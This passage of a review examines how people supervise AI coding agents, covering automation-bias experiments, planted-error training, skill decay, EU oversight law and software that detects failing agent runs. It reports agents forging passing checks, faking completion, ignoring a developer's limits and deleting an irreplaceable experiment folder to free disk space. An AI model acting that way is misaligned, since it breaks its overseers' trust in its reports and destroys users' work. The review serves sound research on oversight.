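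The researchers evaluated Hedwig without real developers, training it on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer. They then ran it once on two small tasks with 11 file changes in total. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, working from written instructions, asked about two of the four and no others. For the permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig made four and Claude Code made none. Hedwig caught more of the important changes partly by asking more often.

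Learning from approvals is also risky because people approve most permission prompts, sometimes without reading them. A developer who does this would train Hedwig to ask for permission less often. Hedwig records how carefully the developer reviews changes, but only a study of real users could show whether that is enough to prevent this.

### Making people judge before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. People either answered before seeing its suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and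 an explanation immediately.

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the comparison groups. They identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People working without AI identified it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm.

Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% without forcing to 67% with it. People may have become more willing to reject any suggestion, good or bad. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). People tended to perform worst on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system most. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the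 results don't show that answering first works best.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this experiment doesn't establish the same effect in software review. Later tests with language models give further reason for doubt. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw a model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with highlighted uncertainty or without a direct answer. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at telling when to follow the advice. In some contexts, people became more confident after relying on it wrongly. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show what effect that had.

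*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to supervising an agent. In the experiment, 214 people received AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After an initial rating, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a critical step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked to proceed.

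The experiment doesn't show that either questions about assumptions or what-if questions help people find errors. The paper concludes that the assumption questions worked best. They did beat the what-if questions on accuracy and overreliance, but neither result differed significantly from the control group's. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found that the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumption questions than with no questions.

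Average workload was similar in all four groups, but some people in separate interviews disliked the extra step. One called the assumption questions "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if questions interrupted their thinking.

### What each design leaves to the supervisor

| Design | Skill it mainly supports | What the supervisor must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace | Noticing a cue | Look for evidence beyond the agent's own record |
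| Checks at intervals | Intervening before an error spreads | Recognise that a step is wrong |
| Hedwig's adaptive check-ins | Noticing actions that may need review | Judge each action and avoid approving it by habit |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Noticing a disagreement | Find out which answer is right |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Choosing what to test, though the benefit is unproven | Run the test and interpret the result |

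None of these designs reliably shows the supervisor which diagnostic test to run, and choosing a test was the step where people most often failed in the experiment with hidden defects. A list of assumptions can suggest one. If the aquarium agent's list includes "child price estimated at $30", the supervisor knows to look up the price. The list won't help if the agent wrongly records the price as found, so the supervisor then has to compare the claim with the aquarium's own page.

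## Whether the skills can be taught and kept

Trainees who have seen an automated aid fail tend to check it more carefully than trainees who have only heard that it can fail. Some of the best evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where researchers simulated a spacecraft whose software keeps the cabin air breathable. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, which each stay visible for 10 seconds.

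### Meeting a failure in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared two ways of preparing 23 engineering students to check a diagnostic aid. They told all the students that the aid might fail and that they needed to cross-check it. About half then trained with an aid that worked perfectly. The others trained with one that raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and an experimenter gave them feedback on their detection after each 20-minute unit.

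Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
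| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups differed sharply on the first missed alarm but hardly at all on the second. One failure during the work apparently taught the warned group what the other group had learned in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages mean little. The feedback may have helped as much as the failures did.

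Students who had learned in training that the aid could miss a fault watched the system more closely between alarms. The training didn't change how they treated diagnoses, and they accepted a wrong one as often as everyone else. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely between alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. By the same reasoning, a developer who has caught an agent weakening a test might read tests more carefully from then on but still never look at the list of changed files.

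In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied whether seeing an automated aid make one wrong diagnosis protects people against being misled by the next. Their 88 engineering students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test. The researchers warned them all to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid misdiagnosed the session's first fault. Then, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one.

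Among the 44 students who had experienced no earlier failure, nine (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had experienced one. The difference is statistically significant on the researchers' test but borderline after a standard correction for small counts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The result is compatible with that conclusion, since training may still make the bias less common.

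Among students who worked through all 20 of the aid's correct diagnoses, those who had seen it fail early checked 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. Their trust in the aid dropped after the failure and slowly recovered as it kept getting diagnoses right, but they kept checking at the higher rate. This is encouraging, although the session lasted about two hours and nobody tested the students again.

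Checking more readings wouldn't have helped all 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, because five of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted its advice anyway. Reichenbach and colleagues call opening a reading without taking it in "looking-but-not-seeing". A developer can do the same with an agent's test output, which is another reason to write down the expected result before opening the output.

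### Why a warning does less

Reichenbach and colleagues describe two feedback loops. Each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequence, so the operator skips more of them. A failure starts the opposite loop, in which the operator trusts the aid less and checking seems worthwhile again.

A warning doesn't break the first loop, because someone who has read that an agent can make mistakes still finds, day after day, that skipping the check saves ten minutes and does no harm. Experiencing a failure changes that, and shows the supervisor what kind of error to expect and where it appears. This would explain why the protection in the 2008 experiment was so specific.

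The simulator also made failures obvious. In the 2010 version, an operator who ordered the wrong repair saw the alarm stay red and had to keep controlling the affected system by hand. A developer who accepts a silent defect gets no such signal, so training would have to reveal failures that developers don't notice in ordinary work.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport security has the same problem of rare errors and missing feedback. Almost no bag contains a bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some studies where at most 10% of images contained one. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

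Many airports respond with threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system makes threats less rare, immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed one, and records their performance (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*).

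Some evidence suggests that encountering more threats improves detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

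In another study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people stop missing rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

That side effect matters because extra hits may come from a lower threshold for objecting rather than better judgement. Suppose training raises a reviewer's hit rate from 60% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%. The sensitivity measure $d'$ goes from 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.89 to 0.67 + 1.18 = 1.85. The reviewer is no better at telling bad work from good, and a company could get the same result by telling people to object more readily.

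More recent work points to a different mechanism, at least in simple displays. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for a rare letter T among Ls. Mixing in "probe" trials with known targets and feedback reduced misses. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that the probes drew people's attention towards the features of the targets that appeared most often. People didn't inspect more items or change how much evidence they required. The benefit seemed to come from people believing that targets were more common, and feedback alone didn't explain it.

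But the benefit depended on how well the probes matched the targets. When people searched for both T and O, probes helped most with whichever letter they contained more often. An older study of baggage searches had a similar result. Sixteen young adults got better at spotting knives in X-ray images, but the improvement disappeared when the size of the knives changed, according to Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. Practice with one kind of coding error may likewise not prepare supervisors for another.

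Planted targets (catch trials) may also be no better than simpler measures. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same images. Double screening is itself a remedy, so this result doesn't show that catch trials are useless.

### What planted errors in an agent's work would need

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes that organisations plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A missed canary could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining.

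This would help show that someone's attention is fading. Teaching a skill that works on new errors is harder, and the baggage research suggests several conditions for doing so.

The errors would have to vary and resemble the ones agents make. A developer who sees ten ignored refunds will probably learn only to test refunds. Drawing the errors from past incidents would help. They would need to include broken limits and unsupported claims of success as well as faulty code, because the Berlin results suggest that practice with one kind of failure doesn't help people detect others.

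Planted errors should not be recognisable as planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that about one projected threat image in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. About 45% of images of loose items in trays looked artificial, compared with about 7% of images of bags. In their experiment with 83 professional screeners, poor alignment made threats slightly easier to detect. They estimate that without this effect, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. A planted coding error could similarly stand out if its style differed from the agent's, and developers might learn to recognise the planting tool's work.

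Feedback would have to show developers how they could have found the error, because learning only that a function was wrong doesn't tell them. A baggage screener who misses a gun, by contrast, can look at the image again and see it. In the experiment with hidden defects, people failed most often at choosing a diagnostic test, so the feedback should include a test that would have exposed the error, such as a refund equal to the charge. Having the developer propose a test before seeing the answer would also help.

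Unlike a projected image of a bomb, a bug planted in real software can do harm, so the error should go into a copy of the code. Otherwise, the tool should remove it automatically as soon as the review ends, before anyone can merge the code or run it elsewhere.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough measure of how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a developer reviews 300 changes a month, of which three contain a serious error, and the company plants 12 more. Serious errors then make up almost 5% of the changes instead of 1%, which might be enough to keep the developer looking. But if the developer catches about 60% of the planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for one month's score extends roughly 28 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 10 points either way takes about 92 planted errors, or nearly eight months. Monthly scores would be fine as feedback, but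 they are too imprecise for judging anyone's performance.

Another approach is to teach people what sound work looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items instead of threats, and could then search simulated bags effectively. This approach is attractive when nobody can list every possible error. It would be harder with code because correct solutions vary so much, but some features of sound work are stable enough to teach. For example, the request covers all the changed files, and a new test fails on the old code.

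### No trial of lasting improvement with agents

No published trial appears to have trained people to supervise AI agents and then tested, weeks later, whether they caught more errors. The nearest evidence is the improvement between rounds in the experiment with hidden defects, but that experiment had only two rounds and no comparison group.

Other recent experiments change what people see while they work instead of training them. Ghosh and colleagues found that asking people questions about AI-written plans gave no clear benefit over a control group, and that feedback was generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors than on error-free ones. None of this shows what people would do once the questions were gone.

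A useful trial would randomly assign developers to receive a warning, ordinary practice, or practice with planted errors and feedback. A month later, they would all review a mix of an agent's work, with plenty of sound work and some containing kinds of error that nobody had practised on. The researchers would count hits and false alarms.

People who evaluate the training shouldn't rely on asking trainees whether it helped. In the hidden-defect experiment, detection nearly doubled between rounds while confidence hardly changed. In the study of displays for Magentic-UI, people became more confident but caught no more errors. A satisfaction survey could therefore greatly underrate or overrate a course's effect.

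### Skills that never form

Domain expertise is the slowest supervision skill to acquire, and AI assistance can get in the way. For the randomised Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior developers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

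The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to recognise what was wrong with code and why. One likely reason is that people working without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

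This was a single short session with a chat assistant, so it shows what people failed to learn that day. It can't show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have, or what happens over a year of work with agents. But agents do more of the work than a chat assistant does, so they could leave people with even less practice.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, while those who handed over the coding or had the assistant do the debugging averaged below 40%. Some ways of using AI may therefore preserve most of the learning. But each pattern covers only a handful of people, and participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may partly reflect curiosity or prior ability. Randomly assigning people to ask for explanations would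 test whether doing so improves learning.

Osmani, a software engineer, gives similar advice in *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), based on experience rather than data. The suggestions include forming a hypothesis before prompting, predicting what might fail, reading the changes and sometimes working through a problem by hand. Agents remove much of the debugging and code review from which Osmani learned, and Osmani warns early-career developers that "plausible code may arrive faster than your ability to judge it". Predicting what might fail looks especially useful for supervisors, because each prediction could become the basis for a diagnostic test.

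*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
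| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at those cases would not see that its senior staff were more than twice as likely as its juniors to withstand a bad suggestion. Expertise protects only partially, since even the most experienced group went wrong on more than half of the bad suggestions. Because the comparison is between different people, it doesn't show that a radiologist who stops practising falls back to the inexperienced group's level.

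### Whether supervising wears skills away

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators to people who supervise AI agents. They argue that a supervisor who seldom has to look for evidence or compare explanations gets worse at both, and begins to approve work because the summary reads well.

They then describe a risk that Bainbridge's operators didn't face. Developers of AI systems often train models on human feedback. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, and a company treats those approvals as signs of good work, training could push agents towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would leave supervisors even less to examine. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern that when people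 who label data miss rare cases, their errors can pass into AI systems through the training labels.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its parts is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from developers, research on older automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence comes from following supervisors of agents over months to see whether they get worse at finding errors. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop.

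They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply shows that supervising agents is harder than using a search engine, not that it destroys skill. Someone who supervises agents every day might get quicker at spotting a loop but worse at debugging by hand, so research would need to measure the two skills separately.

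Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that people need working judgement to use an explanation and that explanations can be wrong. They recommend that organisations schedule regular work without AI, rotate people between assisted and unassisted tasks, and teach them to notice when their attention is slipping. Unlike this training, breaks and rotation don't depend on a tired person realising that they are tired.

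They also suggest monitoring supervisors, for example by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A developer who knows that the company times reviews can leave the window open without reading the code. Planted errors are harder to game, although they raise the same concern about surveillance.

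All of these remedies take working time, and none has been tested as a programme for supervisors of agents. Unaided practice makes most sense for skills that a supervisor needs to judge the work. A developer who never writes database migrations by hand may not need the typing practice, but probably does need to remember what can go wrong in a migration.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and education, but usually not ordinary coding agents. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias,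 which the Article mentions specifically.

The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, so the original date may no longer hold.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify any training. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't define what is necessary. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires practice with failures or a later test of whether the skill has lasted. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must do while giving little attention to whether they realistically can.

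Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak standard, because most of the Berlin students who had only been warned still overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

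## Software that detects when an agent is off track

Software can check every step of a session, which supervisors rarely have time to do. But it needs signs that distinguish runs likely to fail from those likely to succeed. Several research teams have looked for such signs in the traces of coding agents working on standard tasks.

### How failed runs differ from successful ones

The simplest warning sign that software could check is the number of steps an agent takes. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real faults in open-source Python projects. Each agent took more steps on average when it failed than when it succeeded, by between 12.6% and 82.5%. However, this may be because harder tasks both take more steps and are more likely to defeat the agent.

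*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) allows for task difficulty by analysing 9,374 runs by 19 agents that had attempted the same 500 tasks, with a few gaps. The agents' models ranged from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

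Both results can be true at once. Suppose a thorough agent and a hasty one each attempt three tasks.

| Task | Thorough agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Solved in 30 steps | Solved in 15 steps |
| Medium | Solved in 50 steps | Failed after 35 steps |
| Hard | Failed after 70 steps | Failed after 45 steps |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones because it fails on the harder tasks. But on the medium task, the only one with both a success and a failure, the successful run is longer.

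For a supervisor who always uses the same agent, a long run is still some reason to expect failure, because it suggests the task is hard. But it doesn't show that the agent has gone off track, and stopping every long run would cut off some that were about to succeed. The data include only one run per agent on each task, so they can't show whether an agent's longer attempts at a given task fail more often than its shorter ones.

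Repetition looks like a more promising sign that an agent is off track. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) read 120 runs by three agents and labelled how each action related to the previous action and to the agent's stated reasoning.

| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs | Actions at odds with reasoning, successful runs | Actions at odds with reasoning, failed runs |
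|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 7.3% | 0% | 4.8% |

Both signs were more common in failed runs for all three agents. In one run, RepairAgent had a plausible repair and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty one instead. The mistake confused the agent, which continued for more than 30 steps.

These percentages come from only about ten successful runs per agent, and Bouzenia and Pradel didn't control for difficulty. A harder task gives an agent more chances to retry, so repetition could reflect difficulty, just as length does. Mehtiyev and Assunção don't report whether repetition differs between successful and failed runs of the same task, so it's unclear whether it predicts failure among equally hard tasks.

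Repetition may also be a late sign. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, they classified 6,967 mistakes as either fresh errors or consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, including repeated and invalid commands, were the largest group, but only 35% were fresh errors, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. An alarm triggered by repeated commands will therefore often sound several steps after the run went wrong.

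The order in which an agent works is another possible sign. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50), though one agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no testing. They suggest that a monitor could flag runs in which the agent starts editing too early. But each agent worked similarly on simple and complex tasks, so these habits are probably more useful for choosing an agent than for spotting its bad runs. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, found that agents with nearly equal success rates could have consistently different workflows. A monitor tuned to one agent may therefore misjudge another.

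Some failed runs look orderly throughout. Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10, but usually treated a symptom. In one task, the resolution of a chart doubled each time someone saved and reopened it on certain screens. The agent spent 61 steps and edited four files that control the display, but the fault was in the code that saves the chart. The agent's pattern of reading, editing and testing would not have revealed this error.

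### A rule for detecting circling

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a loop detector that is on by default. According to its *agent stuck detector* documentation, the detector checks everything that has happened since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
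| The agent sends messages without any progress or reply from the user | 3 in a row |
| Two different action-and-result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window overflows | Repeatedly |

The detector treats two actions as the same if the tool, the content of the action and the agent's stated thought all match, and two results as the same if the tool and its output match. It ignores differences in ID numbers and event times. When it finds a pattern, it can stop the run.

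Suppose an agent at an online shop needs a list of carriers and tries to open a file that doesn't exist. It gets an error message, then tries the same command twice more with the same reasoning. The third error reaches the threshold, and the detector stops the run. This is a true detection, because repeating the command won't make the file appear.

Suppose the agent has started a build that takes seven minutes. It checks the build once a minute with the same command and reasoning, and each time the reply is "running". The fourth reply triggers a false alarm, although the agent is waiting sensibly. If the build tool included the percentage completed in each reply, the results would differ and the detector would not be triggered.

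In a third case, the agent can't install a package because the company's server requires a password. The agent treats the problem as a wrong address. It tries another address, adds a port number, edits a settings file and then switches to a different installation program. All four attempts rest on the same mistake, but no two commands match, so the detector misses the loop.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve these problems. Raising it from four repeats to eight would prevent the false alarm but let some real loops run for four more steps. Lowering it wouldn't catch the failed installation, because the count never gets past one. Software could instead count how often the same test fails after different edits. That would catch more loops of this kind but would also flag ordinary debugging.

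OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* documentation describes a more adjustable rule. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and its detector is off by default. The detector normally requires all the inputs to a tool to match, but developers can choose which inputs count, so it can catch an agent that adds a new timestamp to every call. Developers can also stop it from blocking a tool that they know repeats harmlessly, which would help with the slow build.

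OpenRouter's detector counts a repeated tool call only if the model has seen the previous result, so five identical calls sent together count as one. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count. As the count rises, the software can record the problem, block the call, pass the next turn to a stronger model or end the run. OpenRouter acknowledges that the detector misses an agent that repeats an idea in different words.

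The two rules also handle a supervisor's messages differently. OpenHands examines only what follows the last user message, so a supervisor who keeps writing "try again" restarts the count each time. OpenRouter lets the agent continue after a new message but keeps the count, so it can catch an agent that immediately repeats the same call.

False alarms also happen in commercial products. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's support forum, a user reports that work with Gemini models stopped with a message about unrecoverable looping. According to a reply, loop detection sometimes triggers wrongly during long tasks with many changes. A supervisor who receives such an alarm should read the last few steps before discarding the work.

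### Checking stated limits and claims of completion

Software needs only the agent's actions and their results to detect circling. To detect not listening, it also needs the limits the supervisor set, and to detect confident improvisation, it needs evidence for what the agent reports.

| Statement to check | Information the software needs |
|---|---|
| "Change only the checkout folder" | The list of changed files |
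| "Don't add any packages" | The project's packages before and after |
| "Don't mark a task as done until I approve it" | The order of messages and actions |
| "Keep the script simple" | A judgement about the code |
| The agent's claim that all tests pass | The result of a full test run after the last edit |
| The agent's claim that voucher orders now work | Trial orders that the agent didn't choose |

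Software can check the first two limits exactly. Comparing the project before and after is safer than searching the agent's commands, because a harmless-looking command may run a script that changes other files. But the comparison detects a change only after it has happened. To prevent an irreversible action, software has to check the action beforehand, as Claude Code's permission classifier does.

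Agents broke the third limit in the sessions collected by Tang and colleagues. To detect this, the software would need to recognise which message counts as approval and which task it covers. The limit on complexity is even harder to check. In one kind of case in the same study, the agent followed its usual practice instead of the developer's explicit preference, as when it added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal. The extra checks might be good programming in another project, so a general test of code quality wouldn't reveal that the agent had broken an instruction.

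These checks don't cover limits that the supervisor never stated. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. Across all runs, they found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of these actions. A standing rule against deleting anything that existed before the session would have caught this deletion, though it would also block some legitimate cleanup.

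Software can detect when an agent's claim of completion relies on outdated test results. Suppose an agent runs all the tests, edits one more file and then reports that every test passes. Software can find the last test run, check whether the agent edited anything afterwards and, if so, mark the claim as unverified, though it may still be true. Rerunning the tests would show whether they pass, but not whether they cover what the supervisor asked for.

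In the study by Tang and colleagues, the agent that wrongly declared all ten parts of a task complete also reported that it had run checks. Software that looked only for some evidence of checking could have approved that report. To find the missing database column, the software would have had to try the feature itself, which requires someone to first describe how the feature should behave.

The software should also use evidence the agent can't alter. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. Tests the agent can't access would expose some of these cases. The software needs to check earlier steps as well as the last one, which looked correct in 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs.

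### Models that read traces

A fixed rule can't detect that four different commands test the same idea, but a language model might. Researchers measure this ability by giving a model the trace of a failed run and asking where the run went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced an early test of this kind, called Who&When. It contains 184 failures by systems in which several agents work together. The correct answer is the earliest "decisive" error, defined as

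$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\},$$

where $\tau$ is the original run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected and later steps adjusted to follow from it, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Three experts chose the steps by reading the logs. The work took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

The researchers tried showing a model the whole log, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. Showing one step at a time worked best for identifying the faulty step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%, while showing the whole log worked best for identifying the responsible agent, at 53.5%. Accuracy at identifying the step fell to nearly zero for the longest logs (93 to 130 steps). Most of these results come from GPT-4o, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

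Later results are better but still modest. In October 2026, *DeFA* reported that the step-by-step method named the exact step of the error in 22% to 27% of the Who&When cases and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is of limited use because many of these logs have at most ten steps. In a ten-step log, always guessing step 5 would come within three steps of any error from step 2 to step 8.

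Rahman and colleagues tested six models on longer runs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score for identifying the first mistake was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, but each one either flagged too many sound runs or missed too many failures. These models are no longer the newest, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of December 2026 would do.

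One reason for the low scores is that a mistake can make later steps look worse than the step that caused them. If an agent misreads a file at step 4 and its program crashes at step 12, a model that judges each step separately may well identify the crash as the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination" and proposes tracing the signs of error back to the earlier steps they depend on. Errors clustered in the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, where a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

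*TrajAudit* (2026) reports that the Who&When methods perform very poorly on coding traces, where tool output often contains irrelevant code and long lists of files. Its own version of the task also supplies the failed test and its error message. A supervisor has neither when a defect is silent, so success on that task wouldn't show that software can find silent defects.

A low score can also understate how useful a model's answer is. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that some runs had several plausible failure points. Many of the "wrong" GPT-5.1 answers it reviewed named a later check or submission in the same chain of events, and a supervisor could start there and work backwards. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs they examined, so asking for the decisive step isn't always sensible.

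Planting errors gives researchers a clearer answer to score against. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step caused the failure. Planted errors may differ from those agents make on their own, so a model that does well on them could do worse in ordinary use.

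### Training a smaller model to find mistakes

Specialised training may help more than a larger general model. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, on traces in which each step was labelled right or wrong. Scout located the first mistake in a trace more accurately than much larger general models, including on scientific tasks that were not in its training data.

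The reward used in training had to account for the rarity of errors. Suppose a run has 30 steps, three of them wrong, and a model labels every step as correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. This model has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, so their average is still 0.5, but their product is 0. A model that catches two of the three errors and wrongly flags three of the 27 correct steps has a product of about 0.59.

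For failed runs, the researchers therefore used

$$r = 0.7R_cR_i + 0.3V,$$

where $V$ is 1 if the model correctly judges that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. The second term gives the model some reward before it can locate any of the errors. A model that flags every step gets no credit from the first term, so it can't earn a high reward just by raising more alarms.

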